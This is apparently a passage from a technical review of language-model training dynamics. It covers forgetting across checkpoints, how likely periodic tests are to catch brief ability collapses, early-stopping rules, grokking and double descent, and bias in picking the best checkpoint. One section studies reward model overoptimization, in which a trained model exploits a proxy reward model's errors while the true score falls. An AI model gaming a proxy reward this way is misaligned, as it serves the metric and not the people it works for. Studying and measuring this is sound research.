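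The second experiment is good preliminary evidence that data can control the behaviour, though it covers one test and one starting checkpoint. It is not evidence about capacity, because well-chosen data could also steer a model with ample capacity for both solutions. Larger models differ in more than capacity, such as in how quickly they learn.

The account also has to explain why the balance changes so abruptly when the data is in random order, since two random stretches of 20 billion tokens will have almost the same overall composition. Either a small difference between them has a large effect, or the model is so near a tipping point that almost any difference could trigger the change. Training again from one checkpoint with the same data in a new order would help tell these apart, because if particular documents cause the collapses, the collapses should move with those documents.

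Wen and colleagues also have not identified the competing circuits in OLMo 3 or Apertus. They described the two modes as distinct algorithms run by distinct circuits in the version posted in May 2026, but more cautiously as different computations in the later abstract. Singh and colleagues traced which layers two strategies shared and where they competed in small models trained on Omniglot. A similar comparison of the checkpoints at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens would be a much stronger test of the capacity account.

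### Questions that a model solved earlier in training

Changes on individual examples can also cancel out within an overall score. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual texts, even though the loss over the whole collection fell smoothly and the data was in random order. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in post-training that they call temporal forgetting, in which models stopped solving problems they had solved at earlier checkpoints.

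The researchers trained three models from the open Qwen2.5 family on about 4,000 mathematics problems. Each model had one run with supervised fine-tuning and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. They saved eight checkpoints per run and had each one answer every benchmark question once, always choosing the most probable next token.

The ever-correct score is the percentage of questions that at least one of these checkpoints answered correctly. The forgetting score is the percentage that some checkpoint answered correctly but the final one got wrong, so

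forgetting score = ever-correct score − final score

The table gives the ever-correct, final and forgetting scores, in that order, as percentages of all questions. OlympiadBench and MATH-500 have mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and training | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 58.7 / 39.7 / 19.0 | 89.6 / 73.8 / 15.8 | 74.7 / 33.8 / 40.9 |
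| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 55.8 / 40.1 / 15.7 | 86.6 / 69.8 / 16.8 | 81.4 / 25.3 / 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 36.1 / 18.8 / 17.3 | 73.0 / 55.6 / 17.4 | 72.3 / 26.8 / 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuning | 26.0 / 11.0 / 15.0 | 66.0 / 36.2 / 29.8 | 65.1 / 13.1 / 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 57.3 / 41.0 / 16.3 | 86.2 / 79.8 / 6.4 | 71.7 / 32.8 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuning | 62.9 / 43.9 / 19.0 | 90.4 / 76.4 / 14.2 | 79.8 / 30.8 / 49.0 |

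The forgetting scores in the table range from 6.4% to 56.1%. By Li and colleagues' own definition, these are shares of all benchmark questions, though the abstract of their May 2025 preprint described them as shares of the final model's errors. Recalculated as shares of final errors, the scores range from 17% to 75% and average about 47%. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO got 20.2% of MATH-500 wrong, so the forgotten 6.4% makes up about a third of its errors. The 2026 version of the abstract has a looser figure, more than 20% of final errors on average.

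### How much of the forgetting is guesswork?

An ever-correct score counts a question as correct if the model gets it right at any of the eight checkpoints, so lucky guesses can raise the score a great deal. Suppose a model guesses independently among four options at every checkpoint. Its chance of being wrong all eight times is 0.75⁸, or 10%, so its expected ever-correct score is 90%. The final checkpoint would be right 25% of the time, so the forgetting score would be 65% even though the model never knew any of the answers.

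All the GPQA-Diamond results in the table are below this baseline, with ever-correct scores of 65% to 81% and forgetting scores of 39% to 56%. The final scores are between 13% and 34%, so most of the models were close to chance or below it. Guesses are unlikely to be independent, because similar checkpoints will often choose the same wrong option, and some answers may not have contained a valid option. Both would lower the ever-correct score. The GPQA results could therefore include a good deal of guessing, which makes them poor evidence of lost knowledge.

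Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose a correction for comparisons between two checkpoints. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a) / (k − 1) of all its answers. For accuracies a₁ before training and a₂ after it, the expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

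(1 − a₁) / (k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the observed share and treat a negative result as zero.

The formula can be applied to an earlier comparison by Li and colleagues between base models and their fully post-trained versions. OpenR1-7B rose from 29.8% to 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while 12.1% of the questions went from right to wrong. The share expected from guessing is 0.702 / 3 × 0.581, or 13.6%, which exceeds the observed share, so the estimated forgetting is zero. The larger S1-32B rose from 43.9% to 55.1%. Its expected share is 8.4% and its observed share was 13.1%, which leaves an estimated 4.7% of questions forgotten.

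This correction may still be too small. It treats a lucky guess as no more likely to turn wrong than any other correct answer, even though the model doesn't know the answers it guesses. Harmon and colleagues give the example of a fall from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, with 10% of answers going from right to wrong. Their formula attributes 2 of those 10 points to chance, which leaves 8, although they put the remainder at about 6. If the model is still guessing on the same questions after training, three-quarters of its lucky answers will turn wrong, and chance accounts for 5 of the 10 points.

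With this correction, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of models and training, less than earlier research had suggested. But they compared each model only before and after training, so their results, unlike the forgetting score of Li and colleagues, would not count a problem that the model learned to solve halfway through and then could no longer solve.

Scores on math problems without answer options need less correction for guessing, because a random number is rarely right. The forgetting scores of 15% to 19% on OlympiadBench are therefore more informative than the larger ones on GPQA. Li and colleagues also tested two of their GRPO models on TheoremQA, a set of 800 science questions without answer options. The forgetting scores were 21.9% and 20.4%, and lucky guessing among options can't explain them.

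Even so, a model may solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others with no change in its ability. If it has the same probability p of solving a problem at each of eight checkpoints, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the problem counts as forgotten is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)⁷)

This is just under 50% for p = 0.5 and still 47% for p = 0.1. Always choosing the most probable token does not remove this variation between checkpoints. More checkpoints can only raise the ever-correct score, so studies that save different numbers of checkpoints are not directly comparable.

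Repeated sampling gives a better picture than a single attempt per checkpoint. Li and colleagues measured how often each of six checkpoints solved each problem in a set of competition problems from 2024. The success rate ranged from 50% to 78% on one problem and from 0% to 22% on another. Every checkpoint solved many of the problems on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt per checkpoint would have made these moderate differences look like whole questions gained or lost. The variation is still useful, because drawing answers from several checkpoints can find solutions that the last one rarely produces.

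Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improves reasoning but weakens other skills, such as understanding the question. They used another language model to classify errors before and after training. The share of reasoning errors fell from 50.2% to 46.1%, while the share of errors in understanding or factual knowledge rose from 42.6% to 45.4%. But the model's accuracy had risen, so the later shares are of a smaller number of errors. Errors in understanding or factual knowledge may therefore have become less common overall, and the shares are not enough to conclude that the model lost those skills.

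### The chance of catching a short-lived change

Suppose an ability disappears, or appears, for a stretch of training of length L, and a developer runs tests at regular intervals of D. If the timing of the episode has no connection with the tests, the wait from its start to the next test is equally likely to be anything from zero to D. A test falls inside the episode if the wait is shorter than L, so

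P(at least one test falls inside) = L / D, up to a maximum of 1

If an episode lasts 0.04 trillion tokens in a run of 6 trillion with 40 evenly spaced checkpoints, D is 6 / 40, or 0.15 trillion, and the chance of catching it is 0.04 / 0.15, or about 27%. With gaps of a fifth of the run, like the later ones in *How2Everything*, the chance would be about 3%. A developer who tested only the final checkpoint would have less than a 1% chance of catching the episode.

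According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family, the 32-billion-parameter model trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each processor. At that speed, 1,000 processors would get through an episode of 0.04 trillion tokens in under six hours and the whole run in about five weeks. Forty tests spaced evenly across the run would be about 21 hours apart.

The calculation assumes that a test run during the episode always detects the change. If it does so only with probability q, because the prompts are poor or there are too few questions, the overall chance of detection is q × L / D. A test that detects the change half the time would reduce the 27% to 13%.

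Many studies space their tests unevenly. If the gaps between tests are D₁, D₂ and so on, and the run has length T, the probability is approximately

Σᵢ min(L, Dᵢ) / T

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 checkpoints from the first stage of OLMo 3's training, which lasted about 1.41 million steps. The step count doubles from each early checkpoint to the next, while the last five span less than 4,000 steps. The largest gap, from step 512,000 to step 1,024,000, covers 36% of the stage. This spacing is sensible for studying early language learning, when models change quickly. But if an episode could occur anywhere in the stage and lasted as large a share of it as in the example above, these checkpoints would have about a 9% chance of detecting it, compared with 13% for 21 evenly spaced ones.

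Repeated episodes are easier to catch. If there are n of them, and their positions are independent, the probability that at least one contains a test is

1 − (1 − L / D)ⁿ

With 40 checkpoints and episodes of 0.04 trillion tokens, the probability of catching at least one episode is 61% if there are three, 79% if there are five and 95% if there are ten. These figures assume that the episodes occur independently. If they recurred every 0.15 trillion tokens, in step with the tests, the tests would catch either all of them or none, and the probability would stay at 27% regardless of their number. Slightly irregular test times would avoid this.

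Researchers may also fail to recognise an episode even when a test falls inside it. On average, only 1.3 of the 40 tests would fall inside any of the five episodes, so the graph would probably show one or two odd scores that a researcher could dismiss as noise. Guaranteeing at least two tests inside every episode requires an interval of no more than L / 2, which in this example means a test every 0.02 trillion tokens, or 300 over the run. Researchers could run fewer tests by saving checkpoints that often but testing the extra ones only around odd scores. This would reveal an episode only if one of the original 40 tests had fallen inside it.

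Researchers are more likely to find longer episodes. Suppose half of all episodes last 0.01 trillion tokens and half last 0.04 trillion. With widely spaced tests, the longer ones are four times as likely to contain a test, so they will make up 80% of those found. The length of the collapse in OLMo 3 is unknown. Wen and colleagues saw it at one checkpoint, between two good ones 0.04 trillion tokens apart, so it lasted less than that and may have been much shorter. Forty evenly spaced tests would therefore have had at most a 27% chance of catching it.

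A series of normal results can rule out frequent episodes more easily than rare ones. If a run had ten independent episodes of 0.04 trillion tokens each, 40 reliable tests would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. If it had only two, the tests would miss both 54% of the time.

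## When should training stop if a score may fall and rise again?

Early stopping forces a developer to act before seeing the rest of the curve. The usual version relies on patience, the number of evaluations without improvement that the rule allows:

1. Test the current checkpoint on the validation set.
2. If its score is strictly better than the best so far, save the checkpoint and set a counter to zero.
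3. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached the patience limit, stop and return the saved checkpoint. If not, train until the next evaluation.

The classic alternative looks at how much worse the score has become. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, defines the generalisation loss at evaluation t as

GL(t) = 100 × (E(t) / E_best(t) − 1)

where E(t) is the current validation error and E_best(t) is the lowest error so far. Training stops when GL(t) exceeds a chosen threshold. The table follows both quantities through one run.

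| Evaluation | Validation error | Best so far | Evaluations without improvement | Generalisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| 6 | 24 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| 7 | 21 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

With a patience of 3, training stops at the sixth evaluation and the developer keeps the checkpoint with an error of 20, although further training would have reduced the error to 16. A patience of 4 would also have stopped training one evaluation too early. Prechelt tested generalisation-loss thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 5, all of which would have stopped this run at the fourth evaluation.

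Prechelt also tested a rule that stops training after the error rises s times in a row, regardless of the lowest error so far. With s = 3, this rule would have continued to the end of the example, because the error rose only twice before it started to fall. Another of his rules divides the generalisation loss by a measure of how fast the training error is still falling. He assumed that a network can repair a loss more easily while it is learning quickly.

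Real curves are rougher than the example. One of Prechelt's curves had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The best stopping point was epoch 205, but its error was only 1.1% lower than at the first deep minimum, at epoch 45. He found that later minima were never hugely different from the first, which makes stopping early a fairly safe choice. But his networks had at most 32 hidden units, and he ended every run after 3,000 epochs or once training progress had almost ceased, so his results would not show a large improvement that came later.

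### Double descent and grokking

In epoch-wise double descent, the test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave some training images random wrong labels. The test error peaked at about the point where the network could fit nearly all its training labels, then fell again. With 10% wrong labels, it ended below its first minimum, so stopping soon after the error began to rise would have kept a worse model. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training data, had a single minimum and did better with early stopping.

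*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) narrowed the range in which this matters by repeating the experiment with 0% to 10% wrong labels and averaging the results over ten random seeds. With no added noise, the test error of the standard ResNet18 fell throughout training. With 2.5% to 5% wrong labels, the error was lowest at the end of training, although at 2.5% the temporary rise was about as small as the ordinary fluctuations. With 10%, the first minimum was the lowest, contrary to the result of Nakkiran and colleagues. They had used a different optimiser, so the level of wrong labels at which the first minimum becomes the best stopping point probably depends on the training settings.

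Stephenson and Lee attribute the second descent to features that are informative but slow to learn. They removed the effect by replacing the final layer's weights with an estimate of their values after unlimited training. With noisy labels, this also gave a lower test error than standard training. A developer who sees a validation score fall can therefore refit the final layer of a saved checkpoint before deciding whether to wait. If the score recovers, the earlier layers still hold the useful information.

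Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network performs well on new examples only long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on half of all possible divisions modulo 97 (arithmetic on remainders after dividing by 97). Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took almost a million steps to reach the same level. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again. With an evaluation every 100 steps, even a patience of 900 evaluations would have ended the run during that rise.

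Such a long delay is not inevitable. In the same paper, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other changes to training. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that grokking can occur even in ridge regression trained by gradient descent, and that changing the training settings can lengthen the delay or eliminate it. Changing those settings may take less compute than waiting.

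Signs of progress may also appear before the score improves. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured the final layer separately from the rest of the network. On small algorithmic tasks, the internal representation improved gradually before test accuracy jumped, while the final layer remained fitted to the training examples. They also traced one published case of grokking and one of double descent to non-standard training recipes. Measuring the representation could help a developer decide whether to keep training when the validation score is flat, although success on modular addition is limited evidence that this would work in a language model.

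Evidence for grokking in language models is mixed. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes a looser version in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose performance on other tasks kept improving after its training loss levelled off.

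In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a delay without relying on the training loss. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They separated pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose phrase had not. For five kinds of grammar, the main model reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. However, the researchers selected kinds of grammar that had a measurable delay, so the result is weak evidence of how common delays are. The delays also all fell within the first 2,000 steps, long before a developer would consider ending a normal pre-training run.

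The danger of stopping before a late improvement is best documented in networks trained for many passes over a small dataset. A developer can reduce it by setting patience, the time to wait for a new best score before stopping, in training steps rather than evaluations. A patience of three evaluations means waiting 3,000 steps if evaluations are 1,000 steps apart, but only 300 if they are 100 steps apart. Noise can also stop training while the underlying score is still improving. Suppose a score improves by 0.1 points per evaluation and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.4. If one result is two standard deviations too high, the underlying trend needs eight evaluations to catch up.

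### Running past the peak of an ability

The opposite mistake is to keep training because the monitored score is still improving, even though the ability that matters has started to decline. Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade in this way in their experiments. Validation questions in the same form as the training data would not have revealed the decline, because the model could have answered them from memory too.

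The decision to stop training has to be based on a test that the model cannot pass without the ability being measured. Two such tests are the in-context test with random labels and the prompts designed to detect mode-hopping.

Average loss can be misleading even when it is measured on the right questions. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% on 99 questions and 10% on one, which it gets wrong. Its average loss is 0.127. If the correct label's probability on the missed question falls to one in a million, the average loss rises to 0.242, but accuracy remains 99%. A stopping rule based on this loss could end a run in which the ability had not changed.

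Two wanted abilities may also peak at different times. A developer can give each ability its own counter, save the best checkpoint for each, and stop only when every counter has run out. This finds both peaks, but the developer may still need a single model. Suppose two abilities have these scores at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Ability A | Ability B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
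| 2 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75 | 55 | 65 |
| 4 | 65 | 70 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 72 | 61 |

The average favours checkpoint 4. If A must stay at 70 or above, checkpoint 3 is best. The developer should set the weights or the minimum score before the run, because afterwards it is easy to justify whichever checkpoint looks best. If no checkpoint is good enough at both, a developer could use two models, or change the training so that the peaks are closer together. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* offers some support for changing the training. It attributes double descent to parts of a network learning at different times, and reports that adjusting the size of their updates can significantly improve early stopping.

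### Why a good score for choosing can be a bad one for stopping

Researchers can use a validation score to decide when to end a run and which checkpoint to keep. Post-hoc selection uses it only to choose the checkpoint, since the run is already complete. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared early stopping with post-hoc selection on the same training runs. They recorded every epoch of each run, then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it.

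The researchers trained classifiers with three loss functions. Cross-entropy is the usual logarithmic loss. PolyLoss adds a further penalty for low confidence in the right label. C-Loss is capped, so a few very wrong predictions cannot dominate the average. For each run, the researchers selected checkpoints by each of the three losses on validation data, or by the target metric. The target was accuracy, macro-F1 (which gives rare and common classes equal weight) or the Matthews correlation coefficient (which uses every kind of correct and incorrect classification).

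The experiments covered 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. For the tabular data, the networks had one hidden layer and between 0.3 and 50 parameters per training example, and were trained for 20,000 epochs. For the images, the researchers trained a ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as ResNet18.

Apicella and colleagues measured the loss from a poor choice as

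gap = (best test score in the full run − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score in the full run

The reported figures are the 95th percentile of this gap, so they describe unusually bad outcomes. The best test score is partly due to luck, so even a good selection method will usually leave some gap. The table gives the macro-F1 results on the tabular datasets, in percent.

| Training loss | Procedure | Selected by cross-entropy | By C-Loss | By PolyLoss | By macro-F1 |
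|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Post-hoc | 31.2 | 21.8 | 31.2 | 17.1 |
| Cross-entropy | Patience | 33.5 | 38.7 | 33.7 | 43.4 |
| C-Loss | Post-hoc | 56.6 | 22.1 | 50.2 | 12.5 |
| C-Loss | Patience | 68.3 | 44.4 | 64.3 | 69.0 |
| PolyLoss | Post-hoc | 32.4 | 25.7 | 32.8 | 17.8 |
| PolyLoss | Patience | 35.0 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 44.0 |

When training ran to completion, selecting by macro-F1 was the best option for every training loss. When patience was used to stop training early, macro-F1 was the worst option for every training loss, and the best was always the loss the network had trained on. By the Matthews coefficient, the same options were best on tabular data. For accuracy, C-Loss was the best patience signal with all three training losses.

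The ranking probably changes because accuracy and macro-F1 stay the same until a prediction changes class, and the patience rule doesn't count a tie as an improvement. In the smallest tabular dataset, the validation set had about 135 examples, so one more correct answer raised accuracy by 0.74 points. A network improving by 0.02 points per epoch would take 37 epochs to get one more answer right, and a patience of 20 would end the run before then. A loss, by contrast, can improve slightly at every epoch. After the run, these flat stretches don't matter, because the developer can see the higher scores that came later.

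On images, the outcome depended heavily on the training loss. For networks trained with cross-entropy, patience based on C-Loss gave an accuracy gap of 1.6%, the same as post-hoc selection. For networks trained with C-Loss, selecting by macro-F1 gave a gap of 3.7% after the full run but 97.2% with patience. In the worst cases, patience evidently stopped training before the network had learned much.

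Patience did slightly better than post-hoc selection in two of the 72 combinations reported. Both involved accuracy on tabular data, with C-Loss as the validation score. Stopping can occasionally help by excluding later checkpoints that would have been wrongly selected because of their validation scores.

The size of these effects depends on the patience setting, which Apicella and colleagues did not vary. Their patience of 20 epochs is only 0.1% of the 20,000 available on tabular data, and a longer patience would bring the results closer to post-hoc selection. They also tested no transformers or language tasks. Their results still suggest a sensible compromise for a language model, which is to use questions that require the ability but decide when to stop by monitoring a graded score, such as the probability of the correct answer. Accuracy can then help choose among the saved checkpoints.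 They did not test combined rules of this kind.

### When the training reward keeps rising

A rising score can be especially misleading in reinforcement learning. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to obtain a high reward. The reward model only approximates these preferences, so the language model may learn to exploit its errors.

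In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then trained a language model against a proxy and scored the language model's answers with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

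They described the gold score, relative to the starting model, by

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and starting models. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data.

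The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

d* = exp(a/b − 1), where R(d*) = b × d*

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, then d* is 4.5, the divergence is 20 and the gold score has risen by 1.8. The formula also gives the cost of missing the peak. At a distance of x × d*, the remaining share of the maximum gain is

x(1 − log x)

Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under that approximation, a run 20% longer than the best length keeps about 98% of the peak gain in gold score, and a run twice the best length keeps 61%. At 2.7 times the best length, the gold score returns to its starting value. A developer therefore doesn't need to stop exactly at the peak, but does need occasional scores from a better judge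 than the proxy.

A common way to limit this problem is to penalise divergence. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their formula also fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

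Later studies support parts of this account. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far optimisation can safely go with a given amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score increased with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the divergence limit should grow with the logarithm itself, so ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to it. For the smallest proxy, a plain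 logarithm fitted the highest gold scores almost as well as the square root did (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model and did not train it against the proxy, so their experiment does not test the reinforcement-learning curve. Gao and colleagues had found that selecting the best of n answers follows a different curve, d(a − b × d), and uses much less divergence than reinforcement learning. A divergence limit from one method is therefore a poor guide to when to stop the other.

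### The cost of stopping and the cost of running on

Early stopping needs little storage, since the developer keeps only the current parameters and the best earlier ones. Its main benefit is shorter training. In Prechelt's 1,296 runs, stopping after eight consecutive increases in validation error instead of two made training about 4.3 times as long and lowered the test error by about 3.5%. That improvement is too small to justify the extra training for someone comparing hundreds of small networks, but it may be worthwhile for a model that many people will use.

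For a large model, saving checkpoints is cheap compared with further training. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, so 40 of them take about 2.6 terabytes. Storing them for a month would cost about $50 at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Extending a planned 6-trillion-token run by 10% would take about 85,000 processor-hours at the speed reported for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, or $170,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. Testing the checkpoints costs extra, but the developer can postpone most tests until there is a reason to run them.

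Saved checkpoints also make stopping too late a less serious mistake than stopping too soon. After training past the peak, a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and has wasted only the extra training. A developer who stops too soon will not know what was missed, and can continue properly only with the optimiser's stored statistics and the position in the training data as well as the parameters. With a common optimiser, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 450 gigabytes for the same model, so it makes sense to save one less often than the parameters alone.

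Stopping early may also mean missing the planned learning-rate decay, and adding a short decay from the chosen checkpoint uses some of the compute saved. Averaging checkpoints may move the best stopping point again. If the budget already covers the full run, it is usually safer to finish it and save checkpoints along the way. Stopping makes more sense when the compute has another good use, or when the score on a direct test of the ability has fallen by much more than its noise and similar past runs give little reason to expect a recovery.

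## Which checkpoint should be kept when the run is over?

Post-hoc selection picks the checkpoint that scores best on the validation set, but that score is usually partly due to chance. It then overstates the checkpoint's ability, and a checkpoint with a slightly lower score may be better.

### How much of the best score is luck?

The winner's score is biased even if each individual score is fair. Let vᵢ be the true ability of checkpoint i and sᵢ its measured score, and suppose that sᵢ equals vᵢ on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the highest score still tends to be too high. If a is the checkpoint with the highest score and b is the one with the greatest true ability, then

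s_a − v_a ≥ s_a − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b

The first step holds because v_b ≥ v_a, and the second because s_a ≥ s_b. The right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's excess on the left averages at least zero.

The excess depends on the number of checkpoints. Suppose the checkpoints are all equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The top score then exceeds the true score by an average of 0.56σ with two checkpoints, 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten. If each of ten checkpoints answered a separate set of 500 questions with 50% accuracy, σ would be 2.2 points and the top score would be about 3.4 points too high on average.

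Real differences between the options reduce the excess only slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered three options whose true values were σ apart. The best option had the highest score 73% of the time, but the winning score was still too high by 0.54σ on average. With gaps of 2σ, the best option won 92% of the time and the excess fell to 0.21σ.

Testing every checkpoint on the same questions also helps, because errors that all the checkpoints share don't affect the choice. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess for ten equally good checkpoints is

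1.54σ√(1 − ρ)

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Given their average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the excess from 1.54σ to about 1.0σ. Checkpoints from one run are probably more alike than these classifiers, so their excess should be even smaller.

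Luck has more influence on scores when a test gives each model different questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same checkpoint was entered twice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places without improving the model.

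Selection bias can also be negligible. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) chose among eight checkpoints using 50 of 100 prompts and tested the winner on the other 50. Across 200 random splits, the held-out score came within 0.003 of the score reported for all 100. This would happen if the same checkpoint won almost every split. But the check can't show whether the 100 prompts as a group happen to favour that checkpoint.

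A separate test set gives a fair score for the winner, but it doesn't improve the choice. To do that, a developer can use knowledge from earlier runs. If the true abilities of checkpoints have a standard deviation of τ around a mean of m, the best estimate of a checkpoint's ability is

m + (s − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With a mean m of 60, a τ of 1 and a σ of 2, a score of 64 becomes an estimate of 60.8. If m is the same for every checkpoint, this adjustment leaves their order unchanged. But if earlier runs usually improved until the end, m should be higher for later checkpoints, and the last one may then have a higher estimate than an earlier one that scored slightly better.

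### What validation data can and cannot improve

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much validation data helps in choosing a checkpoint. They examined 1,038 checkpoints from 75 fine-tuning trajectories, covering 24 combinations of model, task and settings. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on about 2,700 examples of mathematics or commonsense questions. Most runs lasted about 250 steps, with a checkpoint every 25. The median gap between the best and worst checkpoint in a trajectory was 3.5 points, so choosing well seemed to offer a sizeable gain.

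They compared three ways of scoring a checkpoint c on n validation questions. In these formulas, a_c(xᵢ) is the checkpoint's answer to question xᵢ, yᵢ is the reference answer, and 1[...] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

- Generated accuracy is the share of correct answers: (1/n) Σᵢ 1[a_c(xᵢ) = yᵢ].
- Checkpoint agreement is (1/n) Σᵢ 1[a_c(xᵢ) = a*(xᵢ)], where a*(xᵢ) is the most common answer among all the checkpoints in the run. It needs no reference answers.
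- Validation loss is −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p_c(yᵢⱼ), where p_c(yᵢⱼ) is the probability that the checkpoint gives to token j of the reference answer, given the question and the earlier tokens, and N is the total number of answer tokens.

For each trajectory, Chang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, the highest agreement or the lowest loss, and tested it on separate questions. On 60 mathematics trajectories, they compared selecting checkpoints with 32 validation examples and with the full set of 305 to 313. They then repeated the comparison on 12 new commonsense trajectories, with a full set of 1,024 questions and a procedure fixed before training. The table gives differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

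| Task and selection rule | Full set compared with 32 examples | Compared with choosing by loss | Compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics, loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
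| Commonsense, accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense, loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

More validation data improved selection by accuracy and by agreement, and with the full set both rules did better than selection by validation loss. Neither had a clear advantage over keeping the last checkpoint. With 32 mathematics examples, the checkpoint chosen by accuracy scored 0.31 points below the last one (−0.71 to 0.06), and with the full set the two were level. In a test on GSM8K with 1,024 distinct validation questions, the estimated gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points (−0.36 to 1.34).

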